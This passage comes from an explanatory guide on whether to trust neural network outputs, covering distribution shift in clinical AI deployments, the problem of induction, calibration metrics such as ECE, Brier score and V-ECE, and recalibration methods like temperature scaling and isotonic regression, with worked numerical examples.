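External validation tests a network on data from outside its original source. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* (2026) distinguishes tests on a later period, another place, another device and another population, and warns that passing one is no evidence that the network would pass the others. A user should therefore look for a test on data that differs from the original data in the same way their own case does.

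Some systems perform as well in use as they did in development. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) covers a program that uses a language model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Two emergency departments in San Diego began using it in May 2024. These are its results on earlier patient records and in the first six weeks of live use:

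| | Earlier records | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 72.1% | 70.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 52.9% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per patient per hour | 0.0087 | 0.0086 |

A nurse who received a warning could expect it to be right a little more than half the time, which is about the rate expected from the development figures. Six weeks is too short to show slow changes, and the result covers only one health system.

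Other systems lose some performance. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025) combined many studies of programs that detect bleeding in the head. Commercial programs lost an average of 7.7 percentage points of sensitivity and 3.2 points of specificity between validation and clinical use. For one type of bleeding, just inside the skull, sensitivity fell by 13.4 points.

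Programs for the same task can also perform very differently in the same setting. Researchers in India tested several programs that screen for diabetic eye disease and found that sensitivity ranged from 59.7% to 97.7% and PPV from 30% to 87% (*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, 2025). A good result for one program is therefore little evidence about another.

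### How to look for shift

The easiest check is to compare the new case with the description of the test data. The user can ask when and where the developers collected the cases, what devices they used, whom they excluded and how common the outcome was. If the developers tested only adults, a child's X-ray is outside the tested population, however accurate the network was on adults.

Someone who has many new inputs can compare statistics such as average brightness, patients' ages or the share of missing values with those of the test data. *From prediction to practice* (2026) did this for a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. The model was not a neural network, but the method is the same. Prostate scans rose from 2–3% of appointments in the training period to nearly 10% by the end of the project. Appointments with no recorded reason fell from about 14% to 5–6%,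 and that entry had been the model's most useful input. The model's AUC was 0.65 in validation and 0.61 in a live trial. The comparison suggested a cause for the drop, but the hospital could not have used it to predict how large the drop would be.

Developers can also train a second network to tell validation inputs from new ones. If it succeeds, the inputs differ, as they did between the hospitals Zech and colleagues studied. With enough data, the network will almost always find some difference, but many differences don't affect accuracy.

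To check a single case, developers can run an out-of-distribution detector, which flags unfamiliar inputs. One common type compares the network's internal values for the new input with those for the training examples, and flags the input if it is too far from all of them. Softmax confidence is a poor substitute because networks tend to become more overconfident as inputs get further from the training data (Scorzato, 2024, *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*).

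The chance that a flagged input is really unfamiliar also depends on the base rate of unfamiliar inputs. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest, only 16% of the flagged inputs are unfamiliar. An input that isn't flagged may still come from a different population than the one tested. For example, an X-ray from a hospital with little pneumonia can look completely ordinary, and the detector can't pick up the change in the base rate of pneumonia.

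To measure accuracy in the new population, someone has to label a sample of cases from it. Even a small sample is useful. If a network is right on 180 of 200 random local cases, its local accuracy is between about 85% and 93%. But if only 1% of cases are positive, a random sample of 200 will contain about two positives, too few to estimate sensitivity. A user who mainly wants to know whether to believe positive outputs can label a random sample of those instead. The share that are true is an estimate of the local PPV.

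How often a model's positive outputs are right depends partly on what share of the cases are positive. *Extracting Pulmonary Embolism Diagnoses From Radiology Impressions Using GPT-4o* (2025) describes a test of a language model that reads radiology reports for signs of a blood clot in the lung. The hospital took 100 positive and 100 negative reports. The model found all the positive ones and wrongly flagged about 6% of the negative ones, so about 94% of its positive outputs in the sample were right. If only 5% of reports were positive in daily use, and the model's error rates stayed the same, about 47% of its positive outputs would be right.

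A hospital can collect such a sample by running the system with its results hidden from staff before anyone relies on them. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (2026) reports a silent trial of this kind on 884 clinical notes. The system did worse than it had on older records, which the researchers attributed to changes in how doctors wrote notes and in the mix of patients.

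One local test is not enough if conditions keep changing. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical AI systems at a large healthcare organisation, and none kept its validation performance after deployment. In many cases, the systems' probabilities became inaccurate before the systems got worse at ranking patients by risk. Missing inputs and late data gave early signs of trouble, while checks against patients' outcomes had to wait until those outcomes were recorded.

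### Why unlabelled cases do not reveal accuracy

Labels are expensive, but without further assumptions, no method can reliably estimate accuracy from the new inputs and the network's outputs alone. Suppose a network with two classes has processed 1,000 new cases. In one possible world, 900 of its outputs are true. In another, the inputs and outputs are identical, but the relation between input and outcome has reversed, so only 100 are true. Any method that uses only inputs and outputs must give the same estimate in both worlds. An estimate of 90% would be 80 percentage points too high in the second world.

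With an assumption, an estimate becomes possible. Take the network with 95% sensitivity and specificity again, and suppose it gives a positive output to 590 of 10,000 new people. If its sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, we can solve for the base rate:

*b* = (share of positive outputs − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.059 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 1%.

The PPV is then 16%. But the same 590 positive outputs could occur if nobody is ill and the specificity has fallen from 95% to 94.1%, which would make the PPV zero. The outputs fit both explanations equally well, so we need labels or outside knowledge to distinguish them.

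### The assumption that a test cannot supply

Labelling a sample of new cases shows how often the network was right on those cases, but the user still has to assume that the next case is like them.

Scorzato makes this argument about error estimates in general. Infinitely many models fit any set of data, and for any prediction, some of those models make it, so we can't tell from data alone what will happen next. Every estimate of error depends on assumptions that observation can't fully justify. Accepting only assumptions that have passed tests doesn't help, because even Newton's laws passed tests for more than two centuries before physicists found that they don't always hold.

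Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, distinguish two inferences. The first uses the test result to predict how often the network will be right on further cases of the same kind. The second is a person's prediction that the place where the network will be used resembles the place where developers tested it. The first prediction holds in the new place only if the second is correct, and the test contains no evidence about the second. Arguing that such predictions have usually been correct assumes that the past is a guide to the future, which is the point in question. This is the problem of induction, which the philosopher David Hume set out in the eighteenth century.

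Testing more often on the same data doesn't solve the problem. In cross-validation, developers split one dataset in several ways and test on each part in turn. Keevers (2019), in *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation*, points out that the procedure relies on the samples being independent and coming from one unchanging source, and that its results can't show when this is false. He cites Google Flu Trends, which predicted influenza outbreaks accurately for several years and then suddenly got their timing and size wrong.

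Spelda and Stritecky conclude that we can't justify calling a network reliable in new surroundings, but we can justify choosing the best method available. They rely on philosopher Gerhard Schurz's result about a strategy that weights competing methods by their past success. After *n* predictions with *m* methods, the strategy's success rate is at most 1.78 × √(ln *m* / *n*) below that of the best method, however the world changes. For 5 methods and 1,000 predictions, that is about 7 percentage points. The guarantee is only relative to the best method, so if that method is right half the time, the strategy may be no better. The guarantee can justify preferring one network to another, but it doesn't give the probability that an output is true.

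Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, argue that people who rely on a prediction method should state which future populations they consider possible and judge the method across all of them. A simple version is to calculate the PPV for a range of base rates. If the base rate could be anywhere from 1% to 5%, a network with 95% sensitivity and specificity has a PPV between 16% and 50%, and the user can check whether they would make the same decision at both ends.

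The argument from induction shows that no test can give certainty. But it applies equally to physics and medicine, as Scorzato acknowledges, and it doesn't make every assumption equally doubtful. Grote and colleagues discuss a proposal that an output need only be reliable in circumstances similar to the actual ones. This is why local testing helps. Applying a result from New York to Indiana means assuming that two hospitals have similar patients, scanners and recording habits. Applying last month's result to this month in the same hospital means assuming much less, and staff often know whether anything has changed.

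Monitoring can then test that smaller assumption repeatedly. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 of the more than 600,000 patients whom Google's eye-screening network had examined. The network's sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. These results are much better evidence about the next patient in the same programme than a test on the developers' own data. Brant and colleagues recommend such monitoring for all automated screening. Monitoring works with a delay, so after a sudden change, the first patients affected will get their results before anyone has noticed.

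## Measure whether confidence matches how often the network is right

In the running example, a network is right on 900 of 1,000 held-out cases, so a user relying on accuracy alone would assign every output the same 90% chance of being right. The network also gives a confidence for each output, perhaps 0.99 on one case and 0.70 on the next. When the labels are sound and the new case comes from the tested population, the user can read that confidence as a probability only if the network is calibrated.

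### What calibration means

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a network perfectly calibrated if, for every number *p* between 0 and 1,

the probability that an output is right, given that its confidence is *p*, equals *p*.

If a network is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 outputs with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Wrong labels in the validation data distort measured calibration as well as accuracy. If positive cases are rarer in use than in the validation data, a calibrated network usually becomes overconfident in its positive outputs.

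Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, use a rain forecast to explain why calibration is useful. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and being without one in the rain is a loss of 0.9. The best rule is to carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. If the forecast is calibrated, someone who has only the forecast does best by applying this rule to it, even if a better forecaster could have been more precise about that day.

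Calibration is defined as an average over all cases with the same confidence. Network B from the first section was right on 99% of easy cases and 54% of hard ones. If it gave every output a confidence of 0.90, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its prediction on a hard case would still have a 46% chance of being wrong.

### The top answer and every class

Guo and colleagues' definition covers only the class that the network outputs. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) describes a patient for whom a system gives a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. The patient needs the 10% to be accurate as well as the 50%. Class-wise calibration requires the probabilities given to each class to match how often that class occurs. For example, among all cases to which the network gives a 10% chance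 of aggressive cancer, 10% should have it.

The usual definition of calibration ignores which class the network chose, even when it covers only the top answer. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, give an example with two equally common kinds of patient. The network predicts disease 1 for the first kind and disease 2 for the second, always with a confidence of 0.6. It is right 20% of the time about disease 1 and every time about disease 2. Its average accuracy is 60%, so it counts as calibrated, but 0.6 is too high for the first kind of patient and too low for the second. Gupta and Ramdas therefore check calibration separately for each predicted class. In an image network they tested, predictions with an average confidence of 0.545 were right about that often overall, but about 20% of the time for one predicted class and 90% for another.

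*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found a similar difference in classifiers of clinical conditions, with much higher calibration error for the positive class than for the negative one.

The strictest definition considers all the class probabilities together. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) gives a three-class example where the simpler checks find no error. When the network gives the classes probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the true probabilities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. When it gives 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the true probabilities are 0, 0.7 and 0.3. The 0.1 for the first class is wrong both times, but it matches the average of the true values, 0.2 and 0. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of cases needed to check for this grows exponentially with the number of classes, so the check is rarely practical. A developer can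 usually manage the check by predicted class, at least for the classes where a mistake is serious.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram compares a network's confidence with how often it is right. To draw one, a developer needs cases that nobody has used to train the network or adjust its confidence.

1. Run the network on these cases and record each output's confidence and whether the output was right.
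2. Sort the outputs into groups with similar confidence, called bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.
3. For each bin, calculate the mean confidence and the share of outputs that were right.
4. Plot the share against the mean confidence.

If the network is calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal. The network is overconfident in bins whose points fall below the diagonal and underconfident in bins whose points fall above it. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram doesn't show how many cases each bin holds, so a developer should print the counts beside the diagram.

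Suppose the network in the running example, from here on network E, has these results:

| Cases | Mean confidence | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.99 | 665 | 0.95 | +0.04 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 160 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 75 | 0.75 | −0.05 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the calibration figure that scientific papers usually report, according to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026). For each bin, take the size of the gap, ignoring its sign, and multiply it by the bin's share of all cases. ECE is the sum of the results:

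ECE = 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.053.

A quicker calculation is to subtract accuracy from mean confidence over all 1,000 cases. For Network E this gives 0.943 − 0.900 = 0.043, which is smaller than the ECE because the underconfidence in the last row offsets some of the overconfidence in the other two. It is useful to report the two separately. Here overconfidence contributes 0.048 to the ECE and underconfidence contributes 0.005.

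An ECE of 0.053 is an average, so a single confidence can be off by more or less than 5.3 points. Going by the first row, a user can expect outputs at 0.99 to be right about 95% of the time. For outputs at 0.90, it's 80%. That gap of 0.10 is the largest in any bin, which makes it the network's maximum calibration error. Guo and colleagues suggest this measure for high-risk uses.

### How many cases a bin holds

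The share of right outputs in each bin is an estimate, and the formula from the first section gives its uncertainty. For network E's three rows, the 95% intervals are 93.4% to 96.6%, 74.5% to 85.5%, and 66.5% to 83.5%. The first two exclude the stated confidence, so the overconfidence there is probably not due to chance. The third includes the stated confidence of 0.70, so the underconfidence there could be due to chance.

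Bins often hold far fewer cases than these. In Gupta and Ramdas's test, nearly 92% of outputs had a confidence of at least 0.9, which left about 8% for all the other bins. When an outcome is rare, the bin for confident positive outputs can be almost empty. Suppose a network screens 1,000 people for a disease that 10 of them have. It gives 8 positive outputs with a confidence near 0.95, and 7 are right. The Wilson interval for the true share is 53% to 98%, so such outputs could be right about 95% of the time, in line with their confidence, or only slightly more than half the time.

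Very high confidence takes the most data to check. If 40 outputs have a confidence of 0.999 and all 40 are right, that is only weak evidence that the confidence is accurate, because a network that was right only 93% of the time would also get 40 in a row about 5% of the time. To rule out anything below 99.9% by the same standard, a developer needs about 3,000 such outputs without an error.

### How ECE can mislead

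Within a bin, errors in opposite directions cancel. If a developer puts network E's last two rows into one bin, its mean confidence is 0.833 and its share of right outputs is 0.783. ECE falls from 0.053 to 0.043, although the network is the same. Kumar and colleagues proved that the underestimate can be much larger. Whatever bins a developer chooses, a network's binned error can be zero while its true calibration error is at least 0.49. On ImageNet, they measured one network's error as about 0.02 with 15 bins, and finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

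Where a bin boundary falls can matter as much as the number of bins. Gopalan and Hu discuss a network that estimates the probability of a positive outcome for two equally common kinds of case. Suppose it gives 0.49 to the kind that is never positive and 0.51 to the kind that always is. With ten equal-width bins, a boundary at 0.5 separates the two kinds and ECE is 0.49. With eleven, both kinds fall into the middle bin and ECE is 0.

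A milder form of this problem occurs when language models state their confidence in round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and the model gave most of its answers a confidence of 90, 95 or 100. Going from 10 bins to 20 changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value.

Chance raises ECE because the calculation ignores the sign of each gap, so random deviations in different bins add up instead of cancelling. Even if network E were perfectly calibrated, with the same spread of confidence, its ECE would average about 0.009 on 1,000 cases and about 0.03 on 100. The measured 0.053 is well above what chance would produce on 1,000 cases, but it would be much weaker evidence of miscalibration on 100.

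Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied this bias by simulating networks whose true calibration error they knew. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated networks. Detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500 cases, a test could reliably detect only errors above 10%. Bins that each held the same number of cases gave less biased results than the usual bins of equal width.

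Using more bins reduces cancellation but leaves fewer cases in each bin, so chance has a larger effect. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) calculate this effect in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. For a perfectly calibrated network whose confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the measured value averages about *K*/(6*n*), where *K* is the number of equal-width bins and *n* is the number of cases. With 15 bins and 1,000 cases, that is 0.0025, the same as if every confidence were off by 5 percentage points. It is therefore unsafe to compare ECE figures from tests with different bins or different numbers of cases.

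No choice of bins removes the difficulty. Confidence can take any value, such as 0.8731, and a test set will rarely contain two outputs with exactly that value, so a developer has to assume that outputs with similar confidence are right about equally often. Chatterjee and Barber prove that without an assumption of this kind, no method can estimate ECE reliably for every possible network and population, however many cases there are.

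### The Brier score and log loss

Scoring rules avoid bins by scoring each output separately. For an output with confidence *p*, two common scores are:

| | If the output is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (1 − *p*)² | *p*² |
| Log loss | −ln *p* | −ln(1 − *p*) |

The network's score is the average over all cases, and lower is better. A wrong output with a confidence of 0.99 has a Brier score of 0.98 and a log loss of 4.6. At a confidence of 1, its Brier score is only 1, but its log loss is infinite, which makes the network's average log loss infinite too.

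Both scores can also cover every class, as *Calibration of Neural Networks* (Vasilev and D'yakonov, 2023) describes. The Brier score then adds up the squared differences between each class's probability and its outcome, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. The image in the first section had probabilities of 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog, so its score is about 0.15 if the label is chicken and about 1.33 if it is dog. Log loss over every class is the training loss described in the first section.

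Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Suppose an output is right with probability *q* and the network reports *p*. The expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

If a network reports probability *p* for a prediction that has probability *q* of being true, its expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The network can't change the second term, and the first is smallest, at zero, when *p* = *q*. The expected log loss is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope with respect to *p* is (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) − *q*/*p*, which is negative below *q* and positive above it, so the minimum is again at *p* = *q*. If *q* is 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives an expected Brier score of 0.160 and an expected log loss of 0.50, while reporting 0.99 gives 0.196 and 0.93.

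Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome. If a network had an 80% chance of being right, its average penalty would be 0.32 for reporting 0.8 but only 0.20 for reporting 1, so the score would reward overstated confidence.

Accuracy stays the same when only a network's confidence changes, so neither exaggerating the confidence nor correcting it improves accuracy. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) calls a score strictly proper if reporting the true probability does better than reporting any other. The Brier score and log loss are strictly proper, but accuracy isn't. Choosing between networks by accuracy alone therefore doesn't favor those whose confidence matches how often they are right.

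Networks F and G are also right on 900 of the 1,000 cases. Network F gives every output a confidence of 0.90, and network G gives every output 0.99. For each of network E's outputs, the scores below use the mean confidence of the output's row.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network E | 90% | 0.053 | 0.0874 | 0.334 |
| Network F | 90% | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.325 |
| Network G | 90% | 0.090 | 0.0981 | 0.470 |

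The Brier score and the log loss both rank network F ahead of network G, which is overconfident by nine points on every case, but only the Brier score ranks network E ahead of F. F is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help tell one case from another. E is miscalibrated, but it tends to be more confident when it is right. The Brier score reflects both calibration and this tendency (a later section splits it into parts). The log loss ranks F first because E gave 35 wrong outputs a confidence of 0.99, and those outputs account for almost half of E's total log loss. A better Brier score or log loss is therefore not, on its own, evidence of better calibration.

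### Alternatives to binned ECE

Some alternatives keep the bins and reduce the bias. A debiased estimator calculates how much of each gap chance would produce and subtracts it. Roelofs and colleagues propose using equal-sized bins and adding more for as long as the share of right outputs rises from each bin to the next. They also tested which of three recalibration methods each estimator would lead to choosing for ten image networks. The usual ECE led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for three networks, and their own method did for seven.

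Smoothed estimators replace the bins with a moving average that gives nearby confidences more weight than distant ones. This avoids putting similar confidences, such as 0.49 and 0.51, in separate bins, but the developer must choose how wide the average should be or have the program set the width.

Another measure is how far the confidences would have to move, on average, to make the network perfectly calibrated. For the network that gives 0.49 and 0.51, this distance is at most 0.01, because changing every confidence to 0.50 would make it perfectly calibrated. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) describes a measure called smooth calibration error as essentially the best approximation to this distance that one can get from data.

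A small distance doesn't guarantee good decisions, though. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, give the example of an event that happens 75% of the time. A forecaster gives it a probability slightly below 0.75 whenever it will happen and slightly above 0.75 whenever it won't. The distance is tiny, but someone who acts only when the forecast is at least 0.75 will be wrong every time. ECE is about 0.375 here, which reveals the problem.

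Their alternative, the cutoff calibration error, adds up the signed gaps between confidence and outcome within each range of confidence, divides each sum by the total number of cases, and takes the largest result. For network E, the largest is 0.048, from the range 0.90 and above. Developers can estimate this measure reliably from ordinary amounts of data. It also limits how much worse a user can do by acting whenever confidence passes a threshold than by following the best rule under which higher confidence never makes action less likely. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) proposes a measure with a guarantee that also covers less regular decision rules.

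Chatterjee and Barber's method, rankECE, sorts the outputs by confidence and compares neighbours. It subtracts each output's confidence from its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), multiplies each difference by the next one in the list, and averages the products. If the network is calibrated, the differences are independent and average zero, so the products also average zero. If the network is overconfident in some range, the differences there average below zero, so the products of neighbouring differences average above zero. The result estimates the squared version of ECE and does not exceed it on average. It can be too low when calibration changes sharply between neighbouring confidences. For all four language models tested on Amazon reviews, rankECE came closer than binned estimates to a reference value from 50,000 reviews.

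The same calculation provides a statistical test of perfect calibration, but this test can miss an obvious problem. For network E, the test statistic would average only about 1.4, below the 1.64 required to reject calibration at the 5% level. Yet the first row of the reliability table is enough to reject it, because an accurate confidence of 0.99 would mean about 7 errors in 700 outputs, and network E made 35. A test aimed at one range of confidence, chosen before looking at the results, can be much more sensitive in that range than a general test.

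Berta and colleagues measure calibration error by how much recalibration would improve a proper score. If network E's developer replaced its confidences of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70 with 0.95, 0.80 and 0.75, its Brier score would fall from 0.0874 to 0.0840, and the difference of 0.0034 is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The same calculation with a modified score gives the ordinary ECE. Their method, V-ECE, fits the correction on four fifths of the test cases, measures the improvement on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every case has been held out once. An imperfect correction achieves only part of the possible improvement, so the estimate is too low on average, whereas ordinary ECE tends to be too high.

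To compare estimators on data with a known true calibration error, the researchers took the predictions of 176 real two-class classifiers, fitted a model of how often each prediction came true, and drew new labels from that model. On these data, V-ECE was significantly more accurate than ECE with equal-width bins and than a smoothed version of it. But it was statistically tied with ECE using 15 bins with equal numbers of predictions, and a variant of V-ECE with a simpler correction did slightly better. With more than two classes, V-ECE was the most accurate of the five methods tested. Most of the two-class classifiers were already well calibrated, with a median error of 0.012, so the ranking may differ for badly calibrated ones.

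For the top answer, these results favour a reliability diagram with equal-sized bins, showing the number of cases and an interval for each bin, together with the ECE from the same bins. V-ECE is a useful second estimate because its bias tends to be in the opposite direction, and it is the better choice for the probabilities of every class. With only a few hundred test cases, none of these methods can distinguish a well-calibrated network from one whose confidence is off by a few percentage points.

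## Why accurate networks misstate confidence and how to correct it

Network G in the previous section was right 90% of the time but gave every output a confidence of 0.99. Its accuracy could not reveal the mismatch because, as in the first section's example, rescaling the logits changes the confidence but not the answer. Suppose a network gives three classes logits of 4, 2 and 1, and a developer divides all three by a constant *T* before applying softmax:

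| *T* | Logits after division | Confidence in the first class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0.5 | 0.63 |

The network picks the first class in every row. If predictions with these logits are correct 84% of the time, only *T* = 1 gives the right confidence.

Training takes confidence into account because it minimises log loss, a proper scoring rule. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) notes that minimising such a loss would give perfect calibration if the data were unlimited. Real training data are limited, and most networks train on the same examples many times.

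### How training produces overconfidence

Late in training, a large network often classifies almost every training example correctly. Further training can then reduce the loss by making the logits larger. For example, if the logits are 4, 2 and 1 and the labelled class has the logit of 4, the loss is 0.17. Doubling all three logits cuts it to 0.02.

The same change can raise the loss on new cases. Suppose a network gives the same three logits on all 1,000 held-out cases. It is right on 900 of them, and the second class is the true one on the other 100. Doubling the logits cuts the loss on each correct prediction from 0.17 to 0.02 but raises it on each wrong one from 2.17 to 4.02. The average held-out loss rises from 0.37 to 0.42, while accuracy stays at 90%.

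Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. During one stage of training, its log loss on the test images got worse while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who kept the most accurate version would therefore have kept one with worse probabilities than an earlier version.

Guo and colleagues also compared an old design with a newer one on the same photographs. LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, was right on 55% of the test images and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet was right on 72% but had an ECE of 16.53%, mostly from overconfidence. In further tests, calibration got worse as networks became deeper or wider. It also got worse with batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal values during training, and with a weaker penalty on large weights. The researchers did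 not claim that these changes caused the problem. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a later mathematical analysis by Bai and colleagues showing that having more weights than the data require is not the only cause of overconfidence.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) divides a network's held-out loss into the part that an ideal correction of its confidence would remove and the part that would remain. During an image classifier's training, the two parts reached their lowest values at different times. Developers usually stop training when the total loss is lowest, which leaves the network somewhat miscalibrated. The paper also analyses a simple two-class classifier whose inputs follow bell curves. The direction of the classifier's weights determines its accuracy, and their overall size determines its confidence. Only one size gives calibrated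 confidence, and training may not end at that size.

If this explanation is right, a network should also be better calibrated when it is trained on each example only once, because it has less chance to fit individual examples too closely. Berta and colleagues cite several large models that were trained in a single pass and were roughly calibrated. They also cite evidence that such models often lose their calibration when developers fine-tune them (train them further on a smaller dataset for a particular task).

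### Newer networks can be underconfident

The trend that Guo and colleagues saw did not continue. Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image networks from 16 families and found that several of the most accurate recent ones were also among the best calibrated. These included Vision Transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together, whereas convolutional networks slide small filters across the image. The amount of training data did not explain the difference. For one convolutional network, increasing the data for the first stage of training from 1.3 million to 300 million images left the ECE after recalibration at 0.0185.

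Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested a later generation and found a different problem. On ImageNet, the most accurate networks were underconfident:

| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | 81.8% | 0.038 |
| ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) | 86.2% | 0.094 |

ConvNeXt's ECE of 0.094 means its confidence was off by more than nine percentage points on average. Two other recent networks, BEiT and EVA, were also underconfident. The result held with different numbers of bins, an important check because Minderer and colleagues had found that switching between 15 and 5,000 bins could reverse the apparent relation between accuracy and calibration.

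Hekler and colleagues did not identify the cause, but training methods are one possible cause. Mixup, for example, blends two training images and their labels, which penalizes the network for being certain about either class. But these networks also differ from older ones in design and in how much data they were trained on, and nobody has separated the effects.

Studies report both underconfidence and overconfidence. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) had to raise the confidence of CLIP and SigLIP, two general-purpose models that match images to text. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that CLIP, after being adapted to particular sets of classes, was underconfident on those classes but overconfident on new ones.

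Ordinary training still produces very high confidence. In *ADS-C* (2026), a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 had a median confidence of 0.994. At least half its outputs therefore had a confidence of 0.994 or more, and if those confidences are accurate, no more than 0.6% of those outputs should be wrong. The high median alone doesn't prove that the network is overconfident.

A user can't tell from a network's age or accuracy whether its confidence is too high or too low. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* treats overconfidence as the worse error because it creates a false sense of security. Underconfidence is also a problem because people may waste time checking outputs they could have accepted.

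### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling corrects confidence with the constant *T* from the table above, which is called the temperature. The network itself doesn't change.

1. Run the trained network on labelled cases kept out of training, and record the logits.
2. Divide the logits by a trial value of *T*, apply softmax and calculate the average log loss.
3. Repeat with other values to find the *T* that gives the lowest loss.
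4. Divide the logits of every new case by that *T*.
5. Check the calibration on labelled cases that played no part in choosing *T*.

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Finding the best temperature takes a fraction of a second on ordinary hardware. Someone who can see only the probabilities for every class can use their logarithms in place of the logits and get the same result.

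If network G has two classes, a confidence of 0.99 means its logits differ by 4.60. Since G is right 90% of the time, the logits should differ by 2.20, so the best *T* is 4.60/2.20, or about 2.1. Because of chance, an estimate of *T* from 1,000 cases would usually fall between 1.9 and 2.3, but one from 100 cases could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.8.

Very small samples can make the method fail. If the network is right on every case in the sample, the loss keeps falling as *T* approaches zero, and every new output gets a confidence of almost 1. A network that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of getting every case right in a sample of 20.

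A single number also can't correct errors in opposite directions. Network E in the previous section was overconfident at 0.99 and 0.90 but underconfident at 0.70. If it has two classes and every output has the mean confidence of its row, the best *T* is about 1.54:

| Confidence before | Confidence after | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

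The ECE falls from 0.053 to about 0.014, but the confidence in the last row is further from the actual accuracy than before. That row has only 100 of the 1,000 cases, so its larger error adds little to the ECE.

Platt scaling, an older method for two classes, uses two numbers. If *z* is the logit for the positive class, the corrected probability is

1/(1 + *e*^−(*az* + *b*)).

The developer chooses *a* and *b* to minimise log loss on held-out cases. Changing *a* spreads the probabilities out or pulls them together, as 1/*T* does in temperature scaling, and changing *b* moves all of them up or down. The base-rate adjustment from the third section is a special case with *a* = 1, and *b* was −4.6 in that section's example. Even two numbers can be hard to estimate when positive cases are rare. If a sample of 1,000 contains 10 positives, the correction for positive outputs depends mainly on those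 10 cases.

### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning, unlike temperature and Platt scaling, does not assume that one smooth curve can describe the error. The developer sorts held-out outputs into bins by confidence and calculates the share that were right in each bin. That share then replaces the confidence of every new output that falls in the bin. For network E, a new output's confidence of 0.99 would become 0.95.

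As in a reliability diagram, each bin needs enough cases. Wider bins hold more cases, but all the outputs in a bin get the same confidence, even if some are much more likely to be right than others.

Isotonic regression chooses the bins from the data and requires that the corrected confidence never fall as the original confidence rises. The developer lists the outputs from lowest to highest confidence and marks each as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Wherever a value is followed by a lower one, the program replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until no value is lower than the one before it. Suppose five outputs with confidences of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The 1 at 0.70 comes before the 0 at 0.80, so both become 0.5, and the corrected values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

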